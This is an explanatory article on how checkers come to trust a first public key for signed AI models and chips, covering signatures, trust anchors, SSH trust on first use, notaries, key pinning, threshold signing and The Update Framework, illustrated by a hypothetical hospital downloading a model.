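# How First Trust Is Established in the Signing Keys of AI Models and Chips

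## What a signature proves and why the first key is the problem

A digital signature is a short piece of data, computed from a file with a secret key, that lets other people check who signed the file and whether it has changed. Software companies have used signatures for decades. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) traces the practice back to operating-system vendors such as Microsoft, which announced its signing scheme in June 1996. Some AI developers now sign the models they publish, and some makers of AI chips (processors built to train and run such models) put a secret key inside each chip, which the chip can use to sign statements about itself.

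A signer signs with a private key, and anyone checking the signature needs the public key that really belongs to that signer. Someone who has dealt with the signer before may already have it, but a newcomer has to get a first key by some route that no earlier key protects. Registration first ties a key to a name, an account or a device, and any mistakes people make then affect every later check.

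A hypothetical hospital wants to summarise patient notes without sending them to an outside company. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights (the billions of numbers set during training) are published for anyone to run. The model's developer is called Larkfield. The hospital also buys a server with eight AI chips. It has never dealt with Larkfield or the chip maker. It got the model from a hub, a website that stores models from thousands of publishers, and the server from a reseller.

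### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash function H turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits whether the input is one sentence or a terabyte of weights. The same file always gives the same digest, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. If the hospital hashes its copy of the model and gets the same digest as Larkfield, it can treat the two copies as identical.

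A key pair consists of two numbers generated together. The owner keeps the private key, sk, secret and hands out the public key, pk. Working out sk from pk would take far more computing than anyone has. In the procedure that NIST, the US standards institute, prescribes, signing and checking go as follows:

1. Larkfield hashes the model M to get the digest d = H(M).
2. It computes the signature s = Sign(sk, d) and publishes s next to M.
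3. The hospital hashes the file it received, M′, with the same function, to get d′ = H(M′).
4. It runs Verify(pk, d′, s), which returns yes or no.

A "yes" means that whoever produced s held the private key matching pk and applied it to a file with this digest, but it doesn't establish who that was. NIST's *Digital Signatures* describes two assurances that a signature provides: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody has modified it since. The calculation alone provides the second. The first also requires knowing that pk belongs to Larkfield, which the hospital cannot compute from M′, s and pk. Barker, in *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, lists four things a checker needs to be sure of. Two are mathematical: the algorithm's parameters and the public key must be well formed. The other two are that the key pair's owner possesses the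 private key, and who that owner is.

### Integrity, authenticity and provenance

A thing has integrity if it has not changed since a stated moment, and authenticity if it really comes from the party whose name it bears. Provenance is broader. It is the record of who made the thing, what they made it from, and who has handled it since.

Suppose an impostor opens an account on the hub as "Larkfield-AI", uploads a doctored model and posts its SHA-256 digest beside the download button. The hospital downloads the file, hashes it and finds that the digests match. The match confirms the file's integrity, since it is bit for bit what the impostor uploaded, but not its authenticity. As Kalu and Davis point out, a checksum verifies content without identifying the publisher. A signature made with the impostor's own key would not help if the hospital took the public key from the same page.

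A signature check can also fail when no attacker is involved. Suppose the hospital gets the genuine model, and months later a failing disk flips a few bits in the weights. The file still came from Larkfield, but it no longer passes the check.

A file can also be authentic and intact but have incomplete provenance. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) gives the example of a publisher who signs a package once, using the open-source signing service Sigstore, and uploads it to two registries. The two signatures are identical, so the recipient cannot tell which registry delivered the file. A bare signature on a model also does not disclose what data went into it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, therefore separates integrity claims from provenance claims. In an integrity claim, identity A attests that model X has a certain digest. In a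 provenance claim, A attests that process P with inputs I produced X. The provenance claim contains more information, but the hospital's only evidence for it is still A's statement, signed with A's key.

Kalu and Davis concede that signing can be redundant when a user downloads directly from a well-secured registry, but they argue that the need for it depends on how many parties handle the file. A direct transfer involves two, a registry makes three, and a mirror or company proxy makes four. The registry's logins and audit logs protect the file only while it stays on the registry. A hospital whose clinical network has no internet connection may well fetch the model from a mirror and carry it in on a portable drive, beyond the registry's controls. Attackers also break into registries, as they did in 2013 with RubyGems.org, the package server for the Ruby programming language.

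If the hospital has the right public key, it can use a signature to check that the file is the one the author signed, whatever route the file took. In the typical workflow that Kalu and Davis describe, the author publishes the key with the signed package and the user downloads both. A first-time user such as the hospital therefore still has to trust something it downloaded, though this is now a key of a few dozen bytes rather than a file of several hundred gigabytes.

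### Where a chain of keys ends

The usual remedy is a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party or device. A certificate authority is an organisation that issues certificates after checking the applicant. If Larkfield has a certificate, the hospital uses Larkfield's key to check the model's signature and the authority's key to check the certificate. But the hospital also needs a reason to accept the authority's key. A higher authority may have certified that key, but then the hospital needs a reason to accept the higher authority's key.

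Let K₀ be Larkfield's key, K₁ the key that vouches for K₀, K₂ the key that vouches for K₁, and so on. The series can go on forever, run in a circle, or stop. Nobody can check an endless series. The smallest circle is a self-signed certificate, in which a key vouches for itself. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010), published by the internet's technical standards body, observes that such a certificate offers no useful way to establish that its contents are true. An impostor can make one in a second. The remaining option is to stop at a trust anchor, a key Kₙ that the checker accepts without another key vouching for it. According to Reddy and Wallace, any key used to verify a signature must either be a trust anchor or sit in a certificate whose chain ends at one.

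Each checker has its own set of anchors, so two hospitals can run the same check correctly on the same file and get different answers. Someone who steals an anchor's private key can impersonate its owner, and Housley, Ashmore and Wallace warn in *Trust Anchor Format* (2010) that relying on a wrong anchor key has similarly severe consequences. Every later check then succeeds but proves nothing. A checker can limit the damage by restricting what each anchor is trusted for. A hospital, for example, might accept the chip maker's key only for statements about chips. Without such limits, as Reddy and Wallace describe, a key installed to verify timestamps can end up validating certificates because several programs share one store of anchors.

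Cryptography can carry confidence from one key to the next, but the confidence in Kₙ has to come from somewhere else. The possible grounds are few:

| Ground for accepting the first key | What the hospital does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It shipped with software | Uses the keys already in its operating system or download tool | Whoever supplied or altered the software chose the keys |
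| Someone handed it over in person | Compares the key's digest (its "fingerprint") with one that a Larkfield employee reads out | The employee is an impostor, or nobody has time to do this for every supplier |
| It appeared at first contact | Accepts the first key it sees and watches for changes | The impostor got there first |
| An institution vouches for it | Relies on a certificate authority or an official register | The institution errs, or an attacker breaks into it |
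| Many observers see the same key | Compares its key with the one others see, for example in a public log | Everyone sees the same wrong key, or nobody looks |

Reddy and Wallace report that shipped keys and fingerprint comparison are ordinary practice. Because checking fingerprints takes effort, they would ideally do it only for the first set of anchors and use those to protect later changes. In real systems, the grounds for trust also depend on one another, and the chain ends in a purchase, an acquaintance or a habit. A web browser accepts certificate authorities because their keys shipped with it, and the browser came on a laptop that the hospital bought from a shop.

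### The argument from a signature to an origin

When a check succeeds and the hospital concludes that the model is Larkfield's, it is relying on more than mathematics. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The checker knows which party to expect.
2. The first key really is that party's.
3. Only that party has used the private key.
4. The thing in use is the thing that was signed.

Therefore, this thing comes from that party.

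Here, "comes from" means only that the party signed and released the thing, whether or not it made the thing from scratch. If certificates link the trust anchor to Larkfield's key, premises 2 and 3 must hold along the whole chain: the anchor must be the authority's, the authority must have told the truth about Larkfield, and no one but the authority and Larkfield must have used their respective private keys.

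Each premise can fail while the other three hold. Premise 1 fails if the hospital is unsure of Larkfield's proper name and settles on Larkfield-AI, a different party whose key, signature and even certificate are valid for that name. Premise 2 fails if the hospital knows exactly whom it wants but copies the key from a forged web page. Premise 3 fails if a thief copies Larkfield's private key, because the thief's signatures pass the same check as Larkfield's own. Barker's assurance of possession does not rule this out, since it shows that the owner has the private key but not whether anyone else does.

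Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook. The hospital may verify the download on Monday, and an intruder may replace one of the files on Tuesday. The signature may also not cover every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign only some files, such as the weights, while the templates and metadata around them continue to change after signing. Or the signature may not be checked at all. The chip company NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check on download is still a manual job.

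Model signing removes the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only if the hospital got Larkfield's key from somewhere other than the distributor and checks what it actually runs. If the key came from the distributor, the distributor can alter the model, sign it again and supply a matching key. CoSAI claims that signing leaves this risk "completely eliminated", but its own instructions are more careful. They tell users to authenticate the identity behind a signature first, and ideally to verify again just before loading the model into memory.

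If a premise fails, the model may still be Larkfield's, but the hospital has lost its reason for thinking so.

### Origin and safety

Even if all four premises hold, it does not follow that the model is safe. That conclusion needs a fifth premise, that whatever Larkfield releases is safe, and a signature is no evidence for it. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) recounts how someone slowly became a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a file-compression library in Linux systems around the world, and then used that position to build in a backdoor. Another developer found the backdoor by accident in March 2024, before it had spread widely. A perfect check of origin would have correctly traced the backdoored code to the project's own maintainer.

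A developer can also be honest and mistaken. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists poisoned training data among the risks of open models, and Larkfield could unknowingly train on such data and sign the result in good faith. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A developer may add signed claims about these properties, such as a test score, but the signature establishes only who made the claim, not whether it is true. Participants at the industry meeting that Rahman and colleagues report noted that producers' attestations about their own build security can be misleading or fabricated. Conversely, an unsigned model from an anonymous hobbyist may be harmless. Knowing a model's origin does give the hospital someone to hold responsible and the option of refusing that party's models in future.

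### Why models and chips are hard cases

Models are hard to verify because third parties routinely copy and alter them. The hospital may fine-tune Larkfield's model (train it further) on its own notes, or download a version that a stranger has compressed to fit smaller chips. Either change produces a derived model with a new digest, so Larkfield's signature no longer matches, and CoSAI asks whoever made the change to sign the new version. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that operators may combine several models and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) while the system runs, so the combined model may never have existed as a file that anyone could sign. Chips are hard to verify because they pass from the factory through assemblers and resellers, perhaps to a second owner, and they cannot be hashed, since a hash function takes bits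 as its input. The hospital can only test a key inside the chip. A draft taxonomy from the IRTF, a research body for internet technology, distinguishes keys that the device generates itself from keys that a separate system, probably at the factory, generates for it. With either kind, the hospital must rely on other evidence that the hardware around the key is what the maker built.

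## Accepting a key at first contact

A hospital that has no key for Larkfield can accept and store the first one it receives, then raise an alarm if a later one differs. Engineers call this trust on first use, or sometimes a leap of faith. *Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014) defines it as accepting and storing a public key that arrives with a claimed identity, without authenticating the claim. The stored key protects later communication that relies on it from an attacker who sits between the two parties (a "man in the middle"), provided no such attack succeeded during the first exchange. The method therefore assumes premise 2, that the first key belongs to the expected party, and checks only that later keys match it.

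### How SSH uses it

The best-known example is SSH (Secure Shell), the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers. It replaced tools such as telnet, which sent passwords across the network unencrypted. Each SSH server has a key pair, its host key. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, state that the user's program, the client, must know the public half in advance to be sure of reaching the right server. No widely deployed system for distributing such keys existed at the time, so the standard lets the client skip the check on the first connection. Suppose a hospital technician logs in to a server:

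1. The technician types the server's name, and the server sends its public key.
2. The client looks for that name in a local file of known hosts.
3. If the name is not there, the client displays the key's fingerprint and a question: continue or not? If the technician types "yes", the client stores the name and key together.
4. On later connections the client compares the key it receives with the stored one. If they match, the login goes ahead without a prompt.
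5. If they differ, the client displays a warning about a possible attack. Some programs then let the user accept the new key. Others block the connection until the user deletes the old one, as Red Hat's *Event Sequence of an SSH Connection* describes.

The server must also sign data specific to each session, so an attacker gains nothing by passing on the server's genuine public key. The attacker has to offer a different key, open a second connection to the real server while posing as the technician, and relay the traffic between the two. The attacker can then read and alter everything, including the password.

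Ylonen and Lonvick advise against allowing unchecked connections by default, yet they give accepting a key at first contact and storing it as an example of a reasonable strategy. *Challenges in Managing SSH Keys* (Ylonen, 2019) reports that this was still the dominant approach thirteen years later.

### What it adds to encryption, and what a fingerprint check adds to it

Two computers can encrypt their traffic without either knowing who the other is. This stops an eavesdropper, but an attacker who can interfere with the traffic may insert themselves into any connection, because neither side keeps a record of the other. Trust on first use leaves only the first connection open to this attack, provided the client stores the key it accepted. Pham and Aura (2012), in *Security Analysis of Leap-of-Faith Protocols*, found that Google's Chrome browser by default accepted an unrecognised web certificate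 for the current session only, which left each new session as exposed as the first.

Checking the fingerprint over a second channel is stronger because it tests premise 2 directly. The technician telephones the server's administrator and types "yes" only if the fingerprints match. The SSH prompt exists to allow this check. As used here, "trust on first use" means accepting the key without making the call.

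Software can make the comparison instead if the server's owner publishes the fingerprint in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, and signs the entry. For *Fix it*, Hennig, Neef and Mayer scanned 26.5 million German subdomains and found published fingerprints for 10,462, or 0.04%. They could reach an SSH server at 3,267 of those subdomains, and just over half of the 3,267 had unsigned entries or fingerprints that did not match the server's keys. In those cases the client leaves the comparison to the user.

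Neither a stored key nor an encrypted connection helps with premise 1, that the checker knows which party to expect. *Why Key Fingerprints are Important* gives a first-person account of a computer user who meant to connect to a machine at sourceforge.net, typed "soruceforge.net", and answered "yes" to the prompt. The client permanently stored the wrong machine's key, then asked for a password. The client would raise no alarm later, because that machine can present the same key every time.

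An impostor's account on a model hub works the same way. Pham and Aura contrast trust on first use with services that give a name to the first person who asks for it, as free email providers do. The provider decides who owns an address by allocating it, but a real company called Larkfield exists, so the hospital can be wrong about whether the "Larkfield-AI" account belongs to that company.

### The resurrecting duckling

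*The Resurrecting Duckling* (Stajano and Anderson, 1999) describes a precursor of this method for pairing devices. It considers small wireless devices that have to obey one owner without consulting a central server. The design draws on the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's observation that a newly hatched duckling treats the first moving object that makes a sound as its mother. A new device would likewise accept whoever first sent it a secret key as its owner, and would obey that owner from then on. The device accepts a secret that it will share with its owner, whereas an SSH client accepts a public key.

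Stajano and Anderson's running example is a hospital thermometer. A doctor picks one out of a bowl of ten and wants her handheld computer to talk to that thermometer and not to another one nearby. Over radio, she cannot tell which thermometer has answered. Comparing key fingerprints would require a screen on every device, and Stajano and Anderson also considered the procedure tedious and error-prone. They proposed that the doctor touch the two devices together, so that the secret passes through an electrical connection. This step requires no cryptography and leaves no doubt about which two devices are involved.

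The duckling is called "resurrecting" because its bond with one owner can end and a new one can form. When the doctor drops the thermometer back into the disinfectant, it erases its key and its link to the patient and is ready for a new owner. For goods that thieves might want, Stajano and Anderson would let only the current owner trigger the reset, though the manufacturer could hold a master password in case the owner loses the secret. Each reset creates another first contact, so anyone who can force a reset can take over the device.

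### The arithmetic of first contact

Let p be the probability that an attacker controls a client's first contact, and q the probability that the attacker controls any given later one, independently of the others. The deception survives k contacts only if the attacker is present at all of them:

P(deceived through k contacts) = p·q^(k−1)

With p = 0.01 and 1,000 clients whose risks are independent, about 10 clients accept a false key at first contact. The chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.99^1000, or roughly 1 in 23,000, so a method with a 1% failure rate is almost certain to fail for someone. How long those clients stay deceived depends on q:

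| Contacts so far (k) | Clients still deceived, q = 0.01 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | practically 0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.02 | 3.9 |

A laptop that first connects in a café and later from the hospital has a low q. If the attacker has broken into a home router, a computer behind it has a q close to 1, and the independence assumption hardly holds because every connection goes through that router.

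If the stored key is the attacker's, the client warns the user when the attacker is absent and the server presents its genuine key, which does not match. The real server then looks like the impostor. Pham and Aura point out that the user sees the same mismatch whether the attack happened at first contact or is happening now. A user who cautiously rejects the new key may therefore be keeping the attacker's. By then the attacker may also have the password, so the warning limits the damage but does not prevent it.

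An attack at the server's end, for instance on its internet connection, shows every client the same false key. If this happens with probability 0.01, the expected number of deceived clients is still 10, but either all 1,000 are deceived or none are. In the earlier case, about 990 clients hold the genuine key, so a victim can discover the fraud by comparing keys with almost any other client. When the attack is at the server's end, all 1,000 hold the same false key, so they can't discover it by comparing keys with each other.

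### Asking other observers

*Perspectives*, a system that Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig built at Carnegie Mellon University in 2008, lets a client compare the key it receives with the keys that other computers have received from the same server. At least five servers called notaries, at different places on the internet, regularly connect to SSH and web servers and record which key each one presents and when. Each notary signs its records. A client that receives an unknown or changed key downloads these records and applies its own rule, such as accepting the key only if three-quarters of the notaries have recorded it continuously for at least a day.

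Wendlandt and colleagues considered attackers at different points in the network. If the attacker controls only the client's connection, plain trust on first use gives no defence at first contact, but the notaries still receive the genuine key and expose the false one. If the attacker controls the server's connection, the notaries receive the false key too. The client can then rely only on the notaries' record of past keys, and it is safe only if its rule requires a longer record than the attack has lasted. A stricter rule also rejects every honest server that is new or has just changed its key, so it would reject a developer publishing its first model.

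These results come from analysis, not from counts of attacks caught in use. The team did measure performance. One three-year-old machine could check about 1.1 million servers a day at half its capacity, and colleagues used a modified SSH client for nearly a year without noticeable delay. Performance does not seem to have been the obstacle to adoption, yet Ylonen, who has worked with dozens of large enterprises, had not encountered a deployment by 2019. The design also leaves clients with a different first key to obtain, the public key of the authority that lists the notaries. Wendlandt and colleagues suggest shipping that key with the software.

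### Downloading a model once

A hospital that downloads one model from Larkfield and never returns has k = 1. The formula reduces to p, and trust on first use detects nothing because there is no later contact that could trigger an alarm. Trust on first use starts to help when Larkfield signs its second release with the same key and the hospital has kept that key. If Larkfield makes a new key for each release, every download is a first contact.

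The hospital can raise k without waiting for another release. Pham and Aura suggest that a client keep asking a server for its key at random times after the first contact, since an attacker cannot predict those times. If Larkfield posts its key on its website, the hospital could fetch it five times over a week, from different networks, before running the model. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the chance that all five fetches return a false key is 0.01 × 0.5^4, or about 1 in 1,600. Repeated fetching does not help against an attacker who has altered the website, because every fetch returns the same false key.

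### Whether users check

The best-known evidence on user behaviour comes from Gutmann (2011), *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*. Gutmann planned to test whether users would notice look-alike fingerprints, which an attacker can make by generating keys until one has a fingerprint close to the genuine one. In his printed example, the first three bytes and the last byte of the sixteen match, which is enough to fool someone who glances at the ends. To get a baseline, he asked IT support staff at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users how many users had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it had changed during the past several years. The staff could not recall a single case or find a record of one. Gutmann dropped the experiment, reasoning that look-alike fingerprints could not make users verify keys any less often.

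The finding rests on the memory and records of support staff at two organisations, so it would miss users who compared fingerprints with a colleague or gave up on connecting. However, it concerns changed keys, which trigger the client's most alarming message, and users are unlikely to be more careful with the milder prompt at first contact. Ylonen's experience in large companies agrees with the finding. *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, by Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues, tested six fingerprint formats on 1,047 participants, but more readable fingerprints can help only people who compare them.

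Attackers can also avoid the alarming message. Gutmann describes a tool that intercepts a connection and announces a different version of the SSH protocol from the one the server uses. The two versions had separate keys, so the client found no stored key for the announced version and displayed the ordinary first-contact prompt, even if the user had connected to the server before.

Ignoring a warning about a changed host key is often the correct guess. Ylonen estimates that an organisation with 100,000 servers easily reinstalls 2,000 of them every day, typically with new host keys. If employees who had the old keys connected once to each reinstalled server that day, they would see about 2,000 harmless warnings. Ten real attacks would add ten more, and someone who ignored all 2,010 would be right 99.5% of the time. *Short Take* (2020) reproduces an email that told students who had received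 such warnings to delete the stored key and log in again, without giving them a way to check whether the new key was genuine.

Some organisations avoid the warnings by giving many machines the same host key, which undermines premise 3, that only one party has used the private key. Ylonen reports that a technically skilled organisation shared one host key across 30,000 machines. An intruder who copies the key from one machine can impersonate any of the others without causing a mismatch.

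### Why SSH has fared better than its imitators

Pham and Aura asked why such a weak method had succeeded in SSH and whether it would work elsewhere. They compared several protocols by which side starts the connection and which side accepts an unverified key. In SSH the client does both, so an attacker has to wait on the network path between client and server for their first connection. A proposed extension to IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic in general, let either side start the connection and had both accept unverified keys. An attacker could therefore contact a computer without waiting, claim the name of a server that the computer had not yet used, and have its own key stored under that name.

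A second advantage of SSH is that an eavesdropper cannot tell a first connection from a later one. An attacker on a busy wireless network must either interfere with every connection, setting off warnings for everyone who already has the right key, or interfere with none. In the Host Identity Protocol, by contrast, an eavesdropper can recognise a first contact because a client that does not yet know the other side's key sends a blank where the key's hash would go. Firefox had a different flaw. When a user chose to accept an unrecognised certificate, the browser reconnected and fetched the certificate again, so an attacker who noticed the pause could substitute a false one.

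Pham and Aura analysed designs and some existing programs, so their work identifies openings for attack but doesn't show how often anyone uses them. It does suggest what to look for in a tool that downloads models. The hospital starts the transfer, which is favourable. But a tool that requests Larkfield's public key only when it has none stored would reveal every first contact to anyone able to see the requests. Pham and Aura also warn that attackers can predict first logins on a university network when new students arrive. The launch of a developer's first model would similarly draw many newcomers on a known day.

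### The case for and against

Trust on first use is easy to adopt because nobody has to pay or register with a certificate authority. Ylonen and Lonvick argued that security tools improve nothing if people do not use them, and that letting users skip the check would make the internet safer overall even though it weakened the protocol. Dukhovni argues more generally that some protection is better than none. Designers still accept this tradeoff. *Ember* (2026), a messaging system that works without central servers, stores the first key it receives to avoid central trust anchors, although according to its own description the guarantees are weaker than those of certificates.

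How useful it is to accept a key at first contact depends on the alternative. For SSH, the alternative was telnet. *Short Take* argues that website certificates have become free and automatic, so storing the first key would now be a step backwards for websites. For a model whose developer publishes only a bare key, the alternative may still be no check of origin at all. Even then, Dukhovni insists that software must not present an unauthenticated connection as an authenticated one. By the same standard, a download tool misleads the hospital if it displays "verified" after a first contact.

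Supporters also argue that the method forces an attacker to act early and persistently, and that a large-scale attack will set off alarms. *Short Take* accepts this but objects that the alarms reach users, who cannot tell an attack from a routine key change, whereas a public log of certificates can alert the server's operator, who can. This objection is strong when each user must interpret the warning alone. It is somewhat weaker if users have a place to report mismatches, since one competent person may then be enough to expose an attack on thousands.

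Some measures partly solve the problem of legitimate key changes. Publishers can plan a change and sign the announcement with the old key. For cases where the old key is lost, Pham and Aura propose that the administrator give each user a secret word by telephone. The user must encrypt the word with the new key and send it back before logging in. Users then can't just click "yes", but the administrator has to call every one of them. Software could also refuse every key that doesn't match, but Ylonen warns that after an ordinary reinstallation this can cut off access to servers and halt business processes.

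Ylonen considers the method adequate for small, stable environments with technically skilled users, and a hospital that follows a handful of model developers is closer to that than to a company with 100,000 servers. If Larkfield keeps its signing key for years, mismatches will be rare enough to justify a telephone call about each one. A new release can usually wait a day for the answer, so the hospital's software can refuse the file until then.

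## Pinning a key and changing it later

Key pinning means fixing in advance which keys a checker will accept for a given party. A signature from any other key fails, even if an authority vouches for that key. Software pins Larkfield's key if it stores the key and refuses every file without a valid signature from it. If the pinned key really was Larkfield's, premise 2 holds for every later check. But Larkfield will eventually have to change its key, because it loses the old one, someone steals it, or the algorithm becomes too weak. The software will then reject files that Larkfield signs with its new key.

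### Four things that engineers call pinning

| What the checker fixes | What the hospital does | What gets through afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A key shipped with software | Installs a download tool with Larkfield's public key built in | Every file that the key's holder signs |
| A key remembered after first contact | Lets the tool store the key that came with the first download | Every file that the key's holder signs, whoever that is |
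| An authority | Accepts any key for Larkfield that one chosen certificate authority has certified | Every file from any such key, including one that the authority certified by mistake |
| A file hash | Writes the model's SHA-256 digest into its installation script | One file |

Google used the first method when it built the keys for its own websites into its Chrome browser. According to Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017), these keys helped expose an attack on the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011 and a certificate that another authority, TURKTRUST, issued by mistake in 2012. Chrome trusted both authorities, so an ordinary certificate check would not have detected either problem. SSH clients use the second method.

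Pinning a hash has quite different effects from pinning a key. Suppose Larkfield releases version 1 of its model with digest d₁, and later version 2 with digest d₂. The two rules are:

- Pinned hash: accept M if H(M) = d₁.
- Pinned key: accept M with signature s if Verify(pk, H(M), s) returns yes.

The hash rule accepts version 1 but rejects version 2, even though version 2 is genuine. The key rule accepts both, as well as every later version Larkfield signs and anything a thief signs with Larkfield's stolen key. It also keeps accepting version 1 after Larkfield has withdrawn it, so a dishonest mirror operator could send the hospital an old release with a known flaw and a valid signature.

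Once the hospital has pinned the right hash, someone who later steals Larkfield's key cannot change which file the hospital accepts, so premise 3 stops mattering for that version. The hospital can also hash the file again each time it loads the model, which helps with premise 4. But every update needs a new hash from a reliable source, and a hash copied from the Larkfield-AI page would pin the impostor's file. The hospital can combine the two rules by using the pinned key to decide whether a new release is Larkfield's, testing the release, and then pinning the hash of the version it tested.

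### How websites pinned their keys

Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and any of them can certify a key for any website. An attacker therefore needs to deceive or break into only one. Building keys into the browser closed this gap for a few large sites, but Google could not do it for the whole web. Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, gave every site a way to declare its own pins, which became known as HTTP Public Key Pinning:

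1. The browser connects to the site for the first time and checks its certificate in the usual way.
2. The site's reply includes a line listing the SHA-256 hashes of some public keys and a lifetime in seconds.
3. The browser stores the list if the connection had no errors, at least one hash matches a key in the site's certificate chain, and at least one hash does not.
4. On later connections, the browser hashes each key in the chain it has validated and looks for a match in the stored list.
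5. If it finds none, it closes the connection, and the user cannot click past the error.

Evans and colleagues classify this as trust on first use. It is somewhat stronger than the SSH version, because an attacker at first contact needs a certificate that the browser accepts, not just a key of their own.

The unmatched hash in step 3 is the backup pin, which belongs to a second key pair that the site has not yet used and should keep offline. If the site loses its main key, it switches to the backup, which returning visitors' browsers already accept. Without a backup, a site that had pinned only its own key and then lost it would be unreachable for those visitors until their stored pins expired. The site could not correct the pins, because it would have to send the correction over a connection that the browser refuses to make. Evans and colleagues suggested that browsers cap the lifetime of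 pins at about 60 days, which would shorten such an outage but leave infrequent visitors unprotected when their pins expired between visits. The backup also adds a risk, because an attacker who steals it can intercept connections without causing a pin failure.

An attacker could also use pinning to block visitors from a site that had never used it. Someone with a valid certificate for the site's name, perhaps from a careless authority or from having owned the name earlier, could intercept visitors and send them pins for the attacker's own keys. Browsers with no stored pins for the site would accept these and then refuse to connect to the real site for up to the maximum pin lifetime. Evans and colleagues call this hostile pinning.

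Two and a half years after the standard appeared, Palmer (2017), who co-wrote it, proposed removing it from Chrome in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*. He cited an August 2016 count that found 375 of the million most popular websites using it. Site owners struggled to choose pins that would work everywhere, because browser and operating-system makers decide which authorities to trust, and the authorities rearrange their own certificates. Palmer also listed lockout and hostile pinning as risks, though he knew of no confirmed or rumoured case of hostile pinning. The case that pinning was dangerous therefore rests mainly on its design. Keeler (2019), in *intent to unship*, announced that Firefox would also drop the standard.

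Palmer recommended that sites rely on public logs of certificates instead. Several people who replied to him objected that a false certificate appears in a log only after an authority has issued it, and that nobody watches the logs on behalf of small sites. Another, Phillip Hallam-Baker, was not surprised that few sites had adopted pinning, since most care far more about staying reachable than about confidentiality. One participant found it inconsistent that Chrome would keep its built-in pins, which covered Google and a few others such as Facebook and Dropbox, for longer. But Chrome's developers can correct a bad built-in pin in the next software update, whereas a website has no other way to reach its visitors' browsers.

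### Compromise, loss and thresholds

Suppose the hospital has pinned Larkfield's key and Larkfield loses it in a fire. Larkfield makes a new key and emails its customers. If the hospital accepts the email, it could also be fooled by an impostor who never had the old key. If it accepts only announcements signed with the old key, Larkfield cannot produce one, but a thief who copied the key before the fire could. A strict pin keeps out false keys but makes a lost key hard to replace, and a more lenient replacement procedure gives attackers a way around the pin.

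Spare keys lower either the risk of being locked out or the risk of a thief being able to sign, and raise the other. Suppose that over some period each key has a 5% chance of theft and, separately, a 5% chance of loss. If either of two keys is enough to sign, Larkfield is locked out only if it loses both, a probability of 0.05² = 0.25%. But a thief needs only one key, and the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Requiring both keys to sign reverses the two figures.

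A threshold can reduce both risks at once. Under a k-of-n rule, there are n keys and a valid signature needs any k of them. An attacker must steal k keys, while the owner is locked out after losing n − k + 1. If thefts are independent and each has probability p, the attacker succeeds with probability

P(at least k stolen) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys out of n. For three of five keys and p = 0.05, this gives

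10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1 in 860. Losing three of the five leaves the owner with two, one too few, so the probability of lockout is the same.

| Rule | Attacker can sign | Owner can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Either of two | 0.0975 | 0.0025 |
| Both of two | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| Two of five | 0.023 | 0.00003 |
| Three of five | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
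| Four of five | 0.00003 | 0.023 |

Larkfield should choose the row based on which failure would do more harm. An attacker's signature on a model that hospitals use could do harm before anyone noticed, whereas a lockout delays the next release. Three of five therefore looks better than two of five for this purpose.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for distributing software updates that combines thresholds with a procedure for replacing keys. Its designers started work in 2009, building on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides signing among several roles, each with its own keys and threshold. The root role specifies which keys the other roles may use. The root role's private keys should stay offline, for example on hardware tokens in safes, because they are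 rarely needed and everything else depends on them.

A client fetches updates as follows:

1. It loads the root file that came with the software, say version N. The file lists each role's public keys and threshold.
2. It asks the server for version N + 1. If the server has none, the client goes to step 5.
3. It checks that the new file's version number is exactly N + 1. It also checks for enough signatures from the root keys listed in version N, and enough from the root keys listed in the new file.
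4. It stores the new file as its root and returns to step 2.
5. It checks that the latest root has not expired.
6. With the keys in that root, it checks the signatures on three further files. One lists the hash and size of every file on offer, and the other two show that this list is complete and current.
7. It downloads the file it wants and compares the hash.

Suppose version 1 of the root requires two signatures and version 2 requires three. Version 2 then needs two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones. The old signatures show that the previous holders approved the change, and the new ones show that the new holders have working keys. A client that has been switched off for years can catch up by checking every version in turn, even if the intermediate versions have expired.

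The expiry date on the latest root guards against an attacker who controls the server but has no root keys. The attacker cannot forge a new root but can withhold a genuine one, so that clients keep trusting a key the owner has revoked. Once the root they hold expires, the clients stop updating and report a problem. Honest owners must also replace the root before it expires. If Larkfield lost too many root keys to sign a new one, its customers' updates would stop on that date. A hospital network without an internet connection would need someone to bring in newly signed files regularly.

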